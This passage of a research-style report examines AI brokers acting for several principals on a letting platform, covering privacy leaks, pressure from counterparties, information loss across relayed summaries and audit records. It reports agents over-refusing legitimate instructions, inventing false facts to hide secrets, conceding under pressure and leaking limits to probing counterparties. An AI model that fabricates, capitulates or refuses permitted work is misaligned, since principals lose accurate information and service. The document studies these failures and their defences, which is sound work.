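MPAC is still a draft and assumes that the coordinator is honest. A letting platform would probably run the coordinator itself, so Ana and Ben would have to trust the platform to report conflicts and enforce resolutions even when a delay costs it money. A single broker acting for both could also settle their conflict without reporting it. To prevent this, the platform would have to give Ana and Ben separate agents, or make the broker submit each request under the name of the person who made it and let the coordinator compare the requests.

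## Keeping one principal's information from another

The broker may need to know why Ana wants to wait so that it can settle the repair date, but Ben and the contractor do not need to know her reason. The broker also knows that Ben would pay up to $9,000, which the contractor would like to find out. It has to act on both facts without revealing either.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, can be used to judge each message the broker sends. The theory considers who sends a fact, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and the terms on which the person shared it, rather than whether the fact is private or public. A disclosure is appropriate if all of these fit the norms of the setting the fact came from.

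Ana told the broker about her asthma in confidence so it could arrange a suitable date. If the broker tells the contractor, it breaks her terms. The contractor needs to know only that no one may be in the house during dusty work. Ben needs the proposed dates.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory by asking whether the task requires each fact and whether the recipient may have it. The answers can differ. For example, Ana might let a mediator know about her asthma, but the mediator would not need to know about it to divide a bill. The paper also separates a useful fact from a private detail attached to it. To schedule a meeting, an agent has to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment.

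Removing the reason may not be enough, because a contractor told to keep the house empty might guess that the tenant has a lung condition. If the platform gave the same instruction for every dusty job, it would reveal nothing about Ana.

### Four ways to leak a secret

The broker can state a secret outright, for example by telling the contractor that Ben's ceiling is $9,000. It can also hint at one, for example by writing that the landlord "has some room to move". Or it can leak one in a document, for example by mentioning Ana's asthma in the work order after saying nothing about her health in conversation.

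Finally, the broker can give a secret away by how it acts. Suppose the contractor's agent thinks Ben's ceiling is between $7,000 and $11,000, and can ask about prices without committing itself. The broker offers to consult Ben about any price up to $9,000 and immediately refuses anything higher.

| Price the contractor asks about | The broker's reaction | Where the ceiling must lie |
|---:|---|---|
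| $9,000 | Offers to consult Ben | $9,000 to $11,000 |
| $10,000 | Refuses | $9,000 to $10,000 |
| $9,500 | Refuses | $9,000 to $9,500 |
| $9,250 | Refuses | $9,000 to $9,250 |

Each question halves the range, so narrowing it from width W to width w takes log₂(W/w) questions. Here that is log₂(4,000/250), or four. The broker never mentions a ceiling, but the contractor can now raise its quote from $7,400 to $9,000, which would cost Ben $1,600.

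*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested a prompt that tells agents to keep their offers strictly inside the principal's private limit. If the broker refused everything above $8,500, the contractor could discover only that figure, but Ben would lose any deal between $8,500 and $9,000. The broker could also answer fewer questions. If each contractor may submit one firm quote, which the broker accepts or rejects, a rejected contractor learns only that its price was too high. A contractor who quotes for the same landlord many times will still learn more.

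### What PrincipalBench measures

Li and Shi built PrincipalBench, a test for an agent that represents one party and talks to another. The principal briefs the agent in private and can send it further messages. The counterparty talks to the agent through a separate channel, cannot see the briefing, and tries to extract information or concessions. The test covers six types of failure.

| Failure | What the agent does | Example from the test |
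|---|---|---|
| Leakage | States a withheld fact | Tells a buyer the lowest price a car's owner would accept |
| Capitulation | Gives up the principal's position under pressure | Commits to a software contract because a discount ends at midnight |
| Posture | Weakens the principal's position without stating a fact | Says that the seller seems "pretty motivated" |
| Authoring | Puts a secret or a concession into a document | Mentions suspected plagiarism in a summary meant to leave it out |
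| Moderation | Exposes a third party | Confirms to a director that a witness works in the director's organisation |
| Over-refusal (the paper calls it "sanity") | Refuses a legitimate request | Will not share a sourdough recipe that its principal told it to share |

The last type prevents an agent from earning a perfect score by refusing everything. One exchange can also contain several failures. In the paper's example, a car's owner wants $15,000 but would accept $12,000. The agent tells the buyer about the $12,000, then agrees to $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave, and adds that the owner just wants the sale done.

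Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 core items under three prompts, for 108 conversations per model, and repeated the whole test five times. One prompt had no instructions about loyalty. Another added seven rules, such as treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims the agent cannot verify, and declining without naming the category of the secret. The last added a label to each message to show whether the agent was writing to its principal or to someone else.

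A language model judged each conversation, counting it as harmful if the agent made something up, deceived someone, acted against its principal, revealed a private limit or failed to carry out a legitimate instruction. Separately, software searched the agent's messages for the withheld facts.

Nine models caused harm in fewer than 20% of conversations, from 5.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 19.5% for Claude Sonnet. GPT-5 mini (53.6%), GPT-5 (71.1%) and Qwen3.5-27B (75.3%) caused harm in more than half. GLM-4.6 was in between, at 46.0%. The next table shows how often each group failed in three ways, on the core items and on 24 items that Li and Shi wrote later. Only seven of the nine low-harm models have results on the later items.

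| Models and items | Refused or missed a legitimate instruction | Leaked a withheld fact | Leaked a private limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine low-harm models, core items | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Three high-harm models, core items | 67% | 3% | 0% |
| Seven low-harm models, later items | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Three high-harm models, later items | 82% | 1% | 0% |

The models with the worst overall scores were therefore the best at keeping secrets. An operator that chose a broker by its harm score alone would get an agent that was more useful but also more likely to reveal Ana's asthma.

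The effect of the seven rules varied by model. In single runs, they cut harm from 25% to 12% for Qwen3-32B but raised it from 44% to 76% for GPT-5 mini, which already refused too much. Across the nine low-harm models, the rules made no significant difference.

The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the stranger. Agents wrongly refused the principal on nine of 12 items designed to provoke this mistake. The label identifying the reader reduced that to three, even though some counterparties tried to imitate it. For a broker, the label would also have to show which facts each principal may see.

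### Is there a trade-off between leaking and refusing?

Li and Shi argue that current methods can reduce leaks only by making an agent refuse more, or reduce refusals only by making it leak more. Their main evidence comes from attempts to train small models that would do well on both. They first trained models with 8 billion parameters to copy the predictions of a larger model that had the seven rules in its prompt. They then tried to improve on the result in five ways:

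- They repeated the copying process several times. According to the paper, each round improved one measure at the expense of another.
- They applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to the best copy. Harmful conversations rose from 33 to 46 out of 108.
- They repeated an earlier reinforcement learning experiment that had seemed to work. The improvement vanished over five runs.
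- They combined a reward setting that favoured fewer leaks with one that favoured less harm. The combination beat neither.
- They used about four times as much training data. Harm rose from 31% to 37% on the training items and from 40% to 56% on new ones.

They also cite Anthropic's account of its model Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and found that this training contributed to dishonesty. Removing it made the model more honest but easier to scam. This trade-off is between honesty and toughness in negotiation, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

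Five failed attempts, all with small models, do not prove that a better result is impossible. Some of the paper's results suggest that one is possible. Between the second and third rounds of copying with a Llama model, leaks fell from 9 to 7 and refusals from 20 to 15. Li and Shi's claim that no round was better on every measure depends on leaks of private limits rising from 2 to 3. These figures come from single runs, so the differences may be noise. The label identifying the reader is stronger evidence, because Li and Shi report that it reduced refusals without making leaks more likely. Part of the trade-off may therefore come from models not knowing whom they are addressing, which an operator can fix.

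The measurements have limits too. The core items come from the set that Li and Shi used while developing their methods. The counterparties were language models, and people may find more effective ways to apply pressure. Judges agreed on clear cases but not on borderline ones. Copying reduced harmful conversations from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 by one judge's count, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 by another's. Li also has a commercial interest in the subject as an employee of Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and handle disputes by phone.

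Each PrincipalBench conversation has one principal and a counterparty who applies pressure. Ana and Ben are more likely to want the same repair and disagree only about details, so tests in which agents cooperate are also relevant.

### Leaks between agents that cooperate

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three to seven agents on 200 negotiation tasks, such as dividing a budget. Each agent had private information that affected its goals. In one version, the researchers told agents which facts to keep secret and described the penalties for revealing them. In another, the agents had to infer this. The table shows the share of private facts that leaked.

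| Model | No list of secrets | Explicit list of secrets | Part of the explicit-list figure stated outright |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's figure with explicit instructions, but the paper's results show 25.0%. Most leaks were hints, which a check that looked only for the secret itself would miss. For example, an agent hiding a personal financial interest in a solar project might say that the project's success "would really help my financial and career trajectory".

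Agents that kept more secrets also tended to complete less of the task. In an earlier dataset of 158 tasks, *MAGPIE* (2025), agents that leaked 10% or less of their private information reached agreement in 10.8% of cases, compared with 51% overall. Agents that stop negotiating early also have fewer chances to leak, so this doesn't show that secrecy prevented agreement. The later MAGPIE tasks can be solved if everyone's secrets are known, but the paper does not show that agents could solve them without revealing anything.

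In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents with different owners in 100 scenarios. A pair succeeded only if it met every requirement of the task and kept every secret. Pairs succeeded in 54.3% of scenarios on average when GPT-5.1 started the conversation, and in 18.5% when Qwen3-32B did. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded together in 60% of scenarios when GPT-5.1 started and in 43% when Llama did. A platform's broker could therefore benefit from starting the conversation.

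About three-quarters of the worst privacy scores came within an agent's first three turns. Later turns carry risk too, since Yang and colleagues found that privacy declined over long conversations. In about 35% of the cases Park and colleagues sampled from their test, agents kept their secrets but were too vague to be useful. Most troubling, 41% of task failures in their sample occurred because an agent that could not reveal a fact made up a false one. For example, a broker that may not mention Ana's asthma could tell Ben that she is on holiday, and Ben would then make plans based on that false information.

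*AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) measured how many private facts eight models leaked when they had no privacy instructions. Two of its arrangements resemble a broker's position. The leakage rate was 21% to 30% when an agent passed messages between its user and another person, and 6% to 20% when a coordinator collected information from several people. Leakage was highest, at 40% to 67%, between agents that served the same user in different areas of life, such as health and social plans. Wang and Jiang also report that teaching agents to replace a secret with a vaguer phrase could make them bring up the subject more. If an operator tells a broker to say "health considerations" instead of "asthma", Ben may learn that Ana has a health problem when the broker could have said nothing.

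The newest measurements come from Gupta and colleagues, who used 265 scenarios that can all be solved without revealing anything inappropriate. None of the scenarios includes an injected instruction, so the leaks come from ordinary work. When one GPT-5.6 Sol agent had access to everyone's information, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Ana's asthma is the kind of detail that leaked often, because it explains the date she asked for. The agent would probably be less likely to reveal her bank balance, which is unrelated to the task.

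### Protections outside the model

Instructions reduce leaks but do not eliminate them, so an operator can also limit what the model receives or what leaves the system. The following table shows how four such protections address the four ways a secret can leak.

| Protection | Stating it | Hinting at it | Writing it in a document | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate context for each party | Stopped if the context lacks the secret | Stopped if the context lacks the secret | Stopped if the context lacks the secret | Not stopped |
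| Placeholders | Stopped if software controls who sees the value | Not stopped | Stopped if software controls who sees the value | Not stopped |
| Outbound checks | Mostly stopped | Partly stopped | Mostly stopped if checks cover attachments | Not stopped |
| Proofs of a single fact | Stopped for the rest of the record | Not stopped | Stopped for the rest of the record | Not stopped |

A model's context is all the text it can read while it writes. Giving Ana and Ben separate chat windows does not separate their contexts. Yang and colleagues gave each user a private session, but the model read the new messages from every session together. This allows the failure described in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), where a customer service agent loads one customer's account balance and then mentions it to another.

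With separate contexts, one instance of the model talks to Ana and another to the contractor. Software passes a short form between them, with fields for the date and whether the house must be empty. The instance that writes to the contractor is never told about the asthma, so it cannot state or hint at it. Separation also eases the labelling problem in information-flow control, where a broker that has read both Ana's and Ben's secrets is not allowed to write to either of them.

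Gupta and colleagues compared one shared agent with a group of agents that each held one user's information and messaged each other directly. They counted a fact that was inappropriate to share as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs.

| Model | Inappropriate facts leaked, shared agent | Tasks correct, shared agent | Inappropriate facts leaked, separate agents | Tasks correct, separate agents |
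|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 73.7% | 9.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 78.5% | 19.7% | 57.8% |

Using separate agents reduced leaks for all five models, but the models also solved fewer tasks because each agent had to ask the others for what it needed. The agents wrote these messages in free text, and for these models between 10% and 15% of the facts hidden from a user still reached that user's agent. A form with fixed fields would leave less room for such leaks. Even the best combination of model and layout failed in 79.6% of runs, counting any leak or missing fact as a failure.

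Shared memory can expose one principal's information to another, even when each has a separate agent. When Gupta and colleagues gave separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents a common store as well as private ones, the agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. However, the share of facts exposed to the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

Separate contexts also do not hide Ben's $9,000 ceiling if the instance serving the contractor has to act on it. Even if that instance never sees the figure and only asks other software whether a price is acceptable, the contractor can use the answers to narrow down where the ceiling is.

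**Placeholders.** Software can replace a secret with a marker before the model reads it and put the real value back after the model has finished. The model might write "Please send the crew to TENANT_ADDRESS", and the software would fill in Ana's address. This works for names, addresses and account numbers, which the model can handle without knowing, but not for facts the model has to reason about, such as a medical reason for choosing one date over another.

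The software must check who will receive the message before it fills in a value, or it will disclose the secret itself. A placeholder's name can also reveal private information. If the contractor receives a message that still contains "TENANT_MEDICAL_CONDITION", the contractor learns that Ana has a medical condition. Li and Shi similarly note that refusing with "I can neither confirm nor deny" reveals that there is something to hide.

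**Outbound checks.** A filter reads each message before it is sent and removes or blocks anything the recipient should not have. Gupta and colleagues tested two such filters on a shared GPT-5.6 Sol agent. Both reduced leakage of inappropriate facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts that got through also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9% with one filter and 74.6% with the other.

The filter also has to cover internal messages and memory, not just the final output. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran 1,000 scenarios on five older models, with a coordinator that gave work to a second agent. Sensitive data appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs and in messages between the agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of all runs (about 60% of the runs with any leak), sensitive data appeared in an internal message or memory but not in the final output. In a separate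 test, filtering the final output cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%.

These internal figures include data that one agent sent unnecessarily to another in the same system, even if no outsider saw it. They matter more for a broker because the next agent may belong to someone else. For example, if the platform filtered only what people read, Ben's approval agent could receive information about Ana's asthma in an "internal" message.

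Simple filters also miss reworded secrets. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that searching for fixed patterns caught only 8% of leaks, and adding software that recognises names and similar details raised this to 18%. A language model judge caught 92.6%, but it wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless passages. Such a judge has to read Ana's and Ben's secrets to recognise them, so the platform has to protect the judge as well.

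**Proofs of a single fact.** A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If Ben's bank signed a record of his balance in a suitable format, his agent could prove to the contractor that he has at least $7,400 without showing the balance. Ana could similarly use a signed record from her clinic to prove to Ben that a doctor supports the delay, without naming the condition.

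Ben would still learn that the reason is medical. A contractor that asks for proof of $8,000, then $9,000, then $10,000 can also narrow down Ben's balance, the same way it can narrow down his ceiling. The proof covers only the record, so the broker could still mention Ana's asthma in the accompanying message.

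## What is lost when a broker summarises and passes on

Every summary leaves something out, so the broker has to judge which details the reader will need, and the reader can't see what is missing. A broker is right to leave Ana's asthma out of a message to Ben, but leaving the asbestos exclusion out of its summary of the quote led to a $2,100 loss.

### How a statement changes on the way

The examples in this table are invented.

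| Distortion | What the sender wrote | What Ben reads |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The water will be off on Tuesday | Nothing about the water |
| Generalisation | The work takes three days | The work takes a few days |
| Lost condition | $7,400, excluding asbestos removal | $7,400 |
| Lost confidence | The beam is probably sound | The beam is sound |
| Merged sources | One contractor asks $7,400, and another offers a two-year guarantee | $7,400 with a two-year guarantee |
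| Invention | No start date | The crew can start on Monday |
| Different meaning | Deadline: 14 March (the last day to accept the quote) | Deadline: 14 March (the day the work will be finished) |

The asbestos exclusion is one of the lost conditions. By leaving out that one note, the broker changed what the price appeared to cover. Everything in the summary was accurate, so checking each claim against the quote would have found nothing wrong. Catching the omission requires checking that each condition in the quote appears in the summary.

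In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) report most of these distortions in a small test of LAAC, their system for carrying information between people. One agent interviews the author of a scientific paper, another turns the interview into structured notes, and a third answers readers' questions from the notes. For the test, an expert played the author of each of five published computer science papers.

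In the notes on research papers, a result of 94.3% accuracy could become "high accuracy". The notes sometimes misstated how a paper related to earlier work, for example by presenting work it argued against as work it built on. Human raters put the notes' accuracy at 85% to 90% for abstracts and main contributions, but only 60% to 70% for detailed methods and statistics. An exclusion in a contractor's quote is closer to those details than to a main contribution.

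The researchers also processed one interview ten times, varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. A limitation the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten sets of notes. A platform that tested its broker only once on such a message would probably see the limitation included and conclude that the broker was working properly.

The agent that answered questions got 82% of them right when the notes contained the answer. When the notes did not, it made up an answer 31% of the time. That rate is rough, because the test had only 50 questions in three categories, and if the categories were equal in size, 31% is about five invented answers. The agent also credited one paper with another's findings, and it rarely expressed doubt, since the notes did not separate what the author had said from what the system had inferred. If the broker had kept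 only its own summary and Ben had asked whether the price covered asbestos removal, the broker might have told him yes.

### The arithmetic of repeated relays

Suppose a condition passes through n agents, and each keeps it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it survives is

pⁿ

If each agent has a 95% chance of keeping a condition when it passes on a message, and losses are independent, the condition has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of surviving five relays. If the message has three such conditions, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Each agent would have to keep a condition about 99% of the time to give it a 95% chance of surviving all five relays.

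A later agent cannot repair the loss by being cleverer. Imagine two quotes for $7,400, one that includes asbestos removal and one that excludes it. If the broker summarises both as "$7,400", Ben's agent receives the same text in either case and has no way to tell which quote lies behind it. It might guess that there is an exclusion because contractors often have one, but it would make the same guess about both quotes. In information theory, if X is the quote, Y the summary and Z whatever Ben's agent works out from the summary alone, then

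I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The limit disappears if Ben's agent can open the quote or ask the contractor. The crew recovered the lost fact in a similar way, by finding the asbestos in the house, but by then the loss had begun.

The assumption that each step loses details independently is less secure. If the same model performs every step, it will probably treat the same details as minor each time. Most of the losses may also occur at one step. If the first agent drops 5% of conditions and the rest copy what they receive, 95% survive five relays instead of 77%. But if each agent has to fit the message into less space than the one before, the later steps will drop more than 5%, and fewer than 77% will survive.

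### From translation chains to message relays

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A judge model split each result into individual facts and checked them against the original.

In one chain that went through Thai, the original news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the tenth round's version, a bus was fined. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

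Translating through French did far less damage than translating through Thai. In chains that mixed several languages and models, only 5% to 8% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds. But each round contained three or five translations, so the facts had been rewritten 30 or 50 times, many more than a repair quote is likely to be. Rephrasing within English also lost facts, though more steadily. Setting the model's temperature very low nearly stopped the decline after the first two rounds, and a stricter prompt slowed it.

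Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, ran an experiment closer to a broker's work. Each message was a task briefing with 12 made-up facts, such as a person's role, a deadline or a prohibition. Six agents rewrote it in turn, each seeing only the previous agent's version. Zeng compared five formats and two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. After each step, DeepSeek answered 12 questions from the message alone, and software compared the answers with the original facts.

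When DeepSeek did the rewriting, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six relays in every format. Almost all the loss occurred when the first agent put the briefing into the required format. When that format was short lines pairing a label with a value, recall was about 97.3% after the first relay and had not fallen by the sixth. If every relay had independently lost facts at the same rate as the first, only 85% would have survived.

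The small model lost much more. The next table shows the share of facts whose original wording was still in its messages, a measure that does not depend on a judge model.

| Format (small model) | After one relay | After six relays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact exactly | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON, a text format with labelled fields (here a fixed set of six) | 84.2% | 80.0% |
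| Lines of subject, relation and object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Lines of label and value | 72.5% | 59.3% |

With fixed fields, the small model lost many facts at the start but few after that, plausibly because each remaining fact had a set place to go. Prose with a precise instruction still preserved slightly more facts after six relays. Zeng estimates that fixed fields would overtake it after nine or ten, beyond the range of the experiment. Zeng also suggests having a strong model fill in the fields once and letting cheaper models pass them on, but did not test this.

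Zeng then replaced one person's name with a false one after the third relay in chains using the small model. The false name was still there after the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, with no detectable effect on the other 11 facts. The agents could not spot the mistake because nothing else in the briefing pointed to the right name. If the broker misreported a price of $7,400 as $4,700, later agents would probably pass on the error just as reliably.

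### What the agents had been told to do

Every agent in Zeng's experiment had instructions to pass on the complete message. Making DeepSeek finish a small analysis task before rewriting the briefing at each step changed recall by less than two percentage points. But the agents never had to shorten anything. Zeng contrasts the result with a study by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to pipelines that transform content instead of copying it, and a broker transforms content when it summarises.

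*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use language models to simulate human society, shows that how accurately agents pass on a message can depend on their instructions. It reran a telephone game in which 15 agents pass a message along in their own words. The original experiment told them to do so "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the starting message significantly faster. The drift was not significantly different from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the difference was close to significant (p = 0.079), so the two may not be equal.

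The critique did not examine Zeng's experiment, and it measured overall similarity of meaning, which might hardly change if a message lost one exclusion. But it does suggest that Zeng's 97.3% describes a strong model under favourable instructions. An instruction to preserve meaning spoils the experiment for someone studying how rumours spread among people, but an operator can add one to the broker's prompt. It does not guarantee that the meaning survives, because the standard prompt in the translation study also told the models to preserve all the original meaning. It also conflicts with keeping the summary short, and neither Zeng nor the critique measured what a broker drops when told to be both complete and brief.

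### Summaries of summaries

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied agents that have to be brief, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent must set two dials to match a pattern of lamps. In each world, an agent makes one attempt and then writes its successor a note of at most 300 characters. The limit is tight but sufficient. The world's designer wrote a note within the limit that states all the rules, and agents given that note almost always succeed.

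After eight attempts, a chain of eight agents had typically made as much progress as a single agent with its full memory made in about four. All six models did worse in the chain. To find out why, Liu changed what the writer could read and what the next agent received. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four attempts, in the ten worlds where handing over lowered its score most.

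| What the writer of each note can read | What the next agent receives | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---:|
| The previous note and its own attempt | A 300-character note | 1.65 |
| The records of all attempts so far | A 300-character note | 3.47 |
| No one writes a note | The records of all attempts so far | 4.29 |
| One agent makes all the attempts | Its own full history | 4.24 |

Changing agents did no harm in itself, as the last two rows show. Writing each note from the full records instead of the previous note recovered 70% of the loss without making the notes longer. That figure is too high as a general estimate, because Liu picked these ten worlds for their large losses. Across all 56 worlds, the same change recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, it recovered only 40% of the loss on that model's ten worst worlds.

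The notes themselves show the arithmetic of loss at work. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If those were the only changes, the share p of facts in the notes would level off where losses equal gains:

0.11p = 0.14(1 − p), so p = 0.56

The actual share levelled off at about 50%. The agents could recover missing facts only because each one also explored the world itself. Ben's approval agent could not explore the house, and it did not look at the quote.

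Liu's agents had to discover the rules, whereas the contractor already knew about its exclusion, so the size of these losses can't be used to estimate what would be lost in the repair, but the cause may be the same. An agent leaves out an observation when it does not yet know that the observation matters, and the next agent then can't combine that observation with its own later findings. To a broker that knows nothing about the age of Ben's house, an asbestos exclusion may look like standard small print. If another agent then writes a shorter version for Ben's phone, it should work from the quote rather than the broker's summary.

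### Same word, different meaning

A message can arrive word for word and still mislead. Reid and colleagues give the examples of fields called "deadline" and "authorised", which two organisations may each fill in correctly by their own definitions. Suppose Ben's agent marks the repair "authorised" to mean that the money is available, and the contractor's agent takes this as an order to start. The crew then arrives before Ana has agreed to a date. No error message appears, because each agent acts properly on its own reading. An attacker can also exploit this ambiguity.

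A standard form does not solve this, because it fixes the names of the fields but not their meanings. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations agree on definitions in advance, test their agents together, and settle in their contract whose interpretation applies in a dispute. Otherwise both sides can claim that their agent did nothing wrong. They do not measure how much these steps help. Definitions take time to negotiate, and a small contractor that works with five platforms may have to learn five meanings of "authorised". Joint tests find only the misunderstandings that the test cases trigger.

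### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the original with the summary | Reading time, and possible exposure of secrets or hostile text | The recipient may not open it |
| Structured fields | Agreement on a form, and work to fill it in | Facts without a field, and different meanings within a field |
| Quotation with a link to the source | A longer message, and storage of the source | Passages the broker did not choose to quote |
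| Read-back by the recipient | Another exchange before each commitment | Assumptions that the recipient does not state |
| Marking inference apart from report | Longer messages | Omissions, and wrong labels |

Of these options, only forwarding the original lets the recipient recover a fact nobody thought to ask about. Liu's results support forwarding, though they concern agents that read the records, not agents that only have a link to them. In the repair case, someone would have had to read as far as the note to the attachment. If that reading costs $5 per quote, it pays for itself if it prevents a $2,100 loss at least once in every 420 quotes. Forwarding doesn't suit every message. The broker cannot forward Ana's full complaint to Ben if it mentions her asthma, and removing the private parts means the broker is editing the text again.

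If quotes had structured fields, the platform could refuse any quote with an empty "exclusions" field, so a contractor with no exclusions would have to write "none". The contractor, not the broker, has to fill in the field, as with the statement of terms that agents can confirm before a deal. Software should then copy it to Ben unchanged. A model also needs more computing to write fields than prose. DeepSeek's JSON messages were about a third longer than its prose messages written under a precise instruction, and it used four times as much hidden reasoning to produce them.

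Quotation protects against generalisation and invention. If the broker puts "$7,400, excluding asbestos removal" in quotation marks with a link to the page, software can confirm that the page contains those words. Rafi and colleagues proposed links of this kind from each note to the interview, but did not test them. The software's check would also pass if the broker quoted only "$7,400", so Ben would still depend on the broker to choose what to quote.

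In a read-back, the recipient restates the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. Ben's agent might write, "We accept $7,400 for the complete repair, including any asbestos removal", and the contractor would object. If it wrote only "We accept $7,400", the contractor would agree, and the misunderstanding would remain. So the read-back has to state what the recipient assumes, and it has to reach the contractor without the broker rewriting it. Rafi and colleagues suggest a related step, in which the sender approves the system's notes before anyone else uses them. The contractor could then have noticed that the broker's summary left out the exclusion, if it read the summary carefully.

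Marking inference means that the broker writes "the contractor says the crew can start on Monday" if the contractor said so, and "the broker assumes the crew can start on Monday" if it inferred this. This would have helped in Rafi and colleagues' system, where both kinds of statement looked the same. It relies on the model to label its own statements correctly, and it does not recover facts that have been left out. When Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to say which rules it had verified and to record what it could not explain, in notes of up to 1,500 characters, scores were no better than with a plain request (3.49 against 3.83). A ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points did not help with short notes either. Allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 was enough to raise the score from 1.65 to 3.83, and a limit of 3,000 did not raise it further.

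For a quote like Ben's, the simplest effective safeguard is probably to require the contractor to fill in an exclusions field, with the original quote attached. A read-back is worth the delay when the work is expensive or hard to undo. If the contractor had left the exclusion out of its own quote, Ben could have learned of it only by asking the contractor directly.

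## Records that let others reconstruct what happened

After the crew finds asbestos, Ben wants to know why nobody told him about the exclusion. He asks the contractor, the platform and the company that runs his approval agent for their logs, and all three hand them over.

| Log | Entries |
|---|---|
| Contractor | 10:31 Sent quote for $7,400 with attachment |
| Platform | 10:31 Received quote. 10:42 Sent summary to landlord's agent |
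| Ben's approval agent | 10:42 Received summary. 10:43 Approved $7,400 |

Every entry is true, and no event is missing. But Ben still can't tell whether the attachment got lost on its way to the platform, the broker left out the exclusion, or his own agent overlooked it, because none of the logs contains the exact content that passed from one party to the next.

### The broken attribution chain

An August 2026 opinion piece in Observer describes the same problem in medicine. One agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent dispenses it and a drone delivers the wrong drug. Each company can at best produce a log showing that it was not at fault, and the patient blames whichever company they can see.

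Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. It occurs when agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join their records. Each organisation can see only its own agents' part of the information. The link between an agent and its principal can also be missing. Ben might learn which agent dropped the exclusion and still not know which company has to answer for it.

The proposed remedy is a joint audit trail. Each organisation records and signs what its own agents do, a shared identity system links the agents to their principals, and the combined log reveals any later tampering. This works only if the separate records contain enough information to join them.

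### What to record at each handoff

The next table shows a completed record for the broker's summary. A hash is a short string that software computes from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different hash, so the sender and the recipient can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same message.

| Field | Entry for the summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The platform's broker, instance 52 | Which agent wrote this? |
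| Principal | Ben, for repair job 208 | For whom was it acting? |
| Authority relied on | Ben's grant 17: request quotes, spend up to $8,000 | What permitted it to act? |
| Message received | The contractor's quote and attachment, with their hashes | What did the broker have in front of it? |
| Message sent | "The contractor will do the repair for $7,400", with its hash | What did Ben's agent learn? |
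| Sources used | The full quote and attachment, and nothing else | Did the exclusion reach the model? |
| Model and configuration | Model version, instructions (version 12), temperature | Can someone repeat the step? |
| Time | 10:42:07, after message 12 | What had already happened? |
| Recipient's acknowledgement | Ben's agent confirms the same hash at 10:42:09 | Did the message arrive unchanged? |

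Ben can answer his question from this record in a minute. The exclusion appears in the message the broker received but not in the one it sent, so the broker lost it. Ben's own agent never received the exclusion, although it could have asked for the original message.

Software outside the model should fill in each record's fields, because a model's account of its own work may be wrong. That software can record which documents the model received, but not which ones influenced its answer. The sender field should identify the particular running copy of the broker, since a platform may run hundreds of copies of the same model. Somebody also has to keep the full texts, because no one can recover a quote from its hash.

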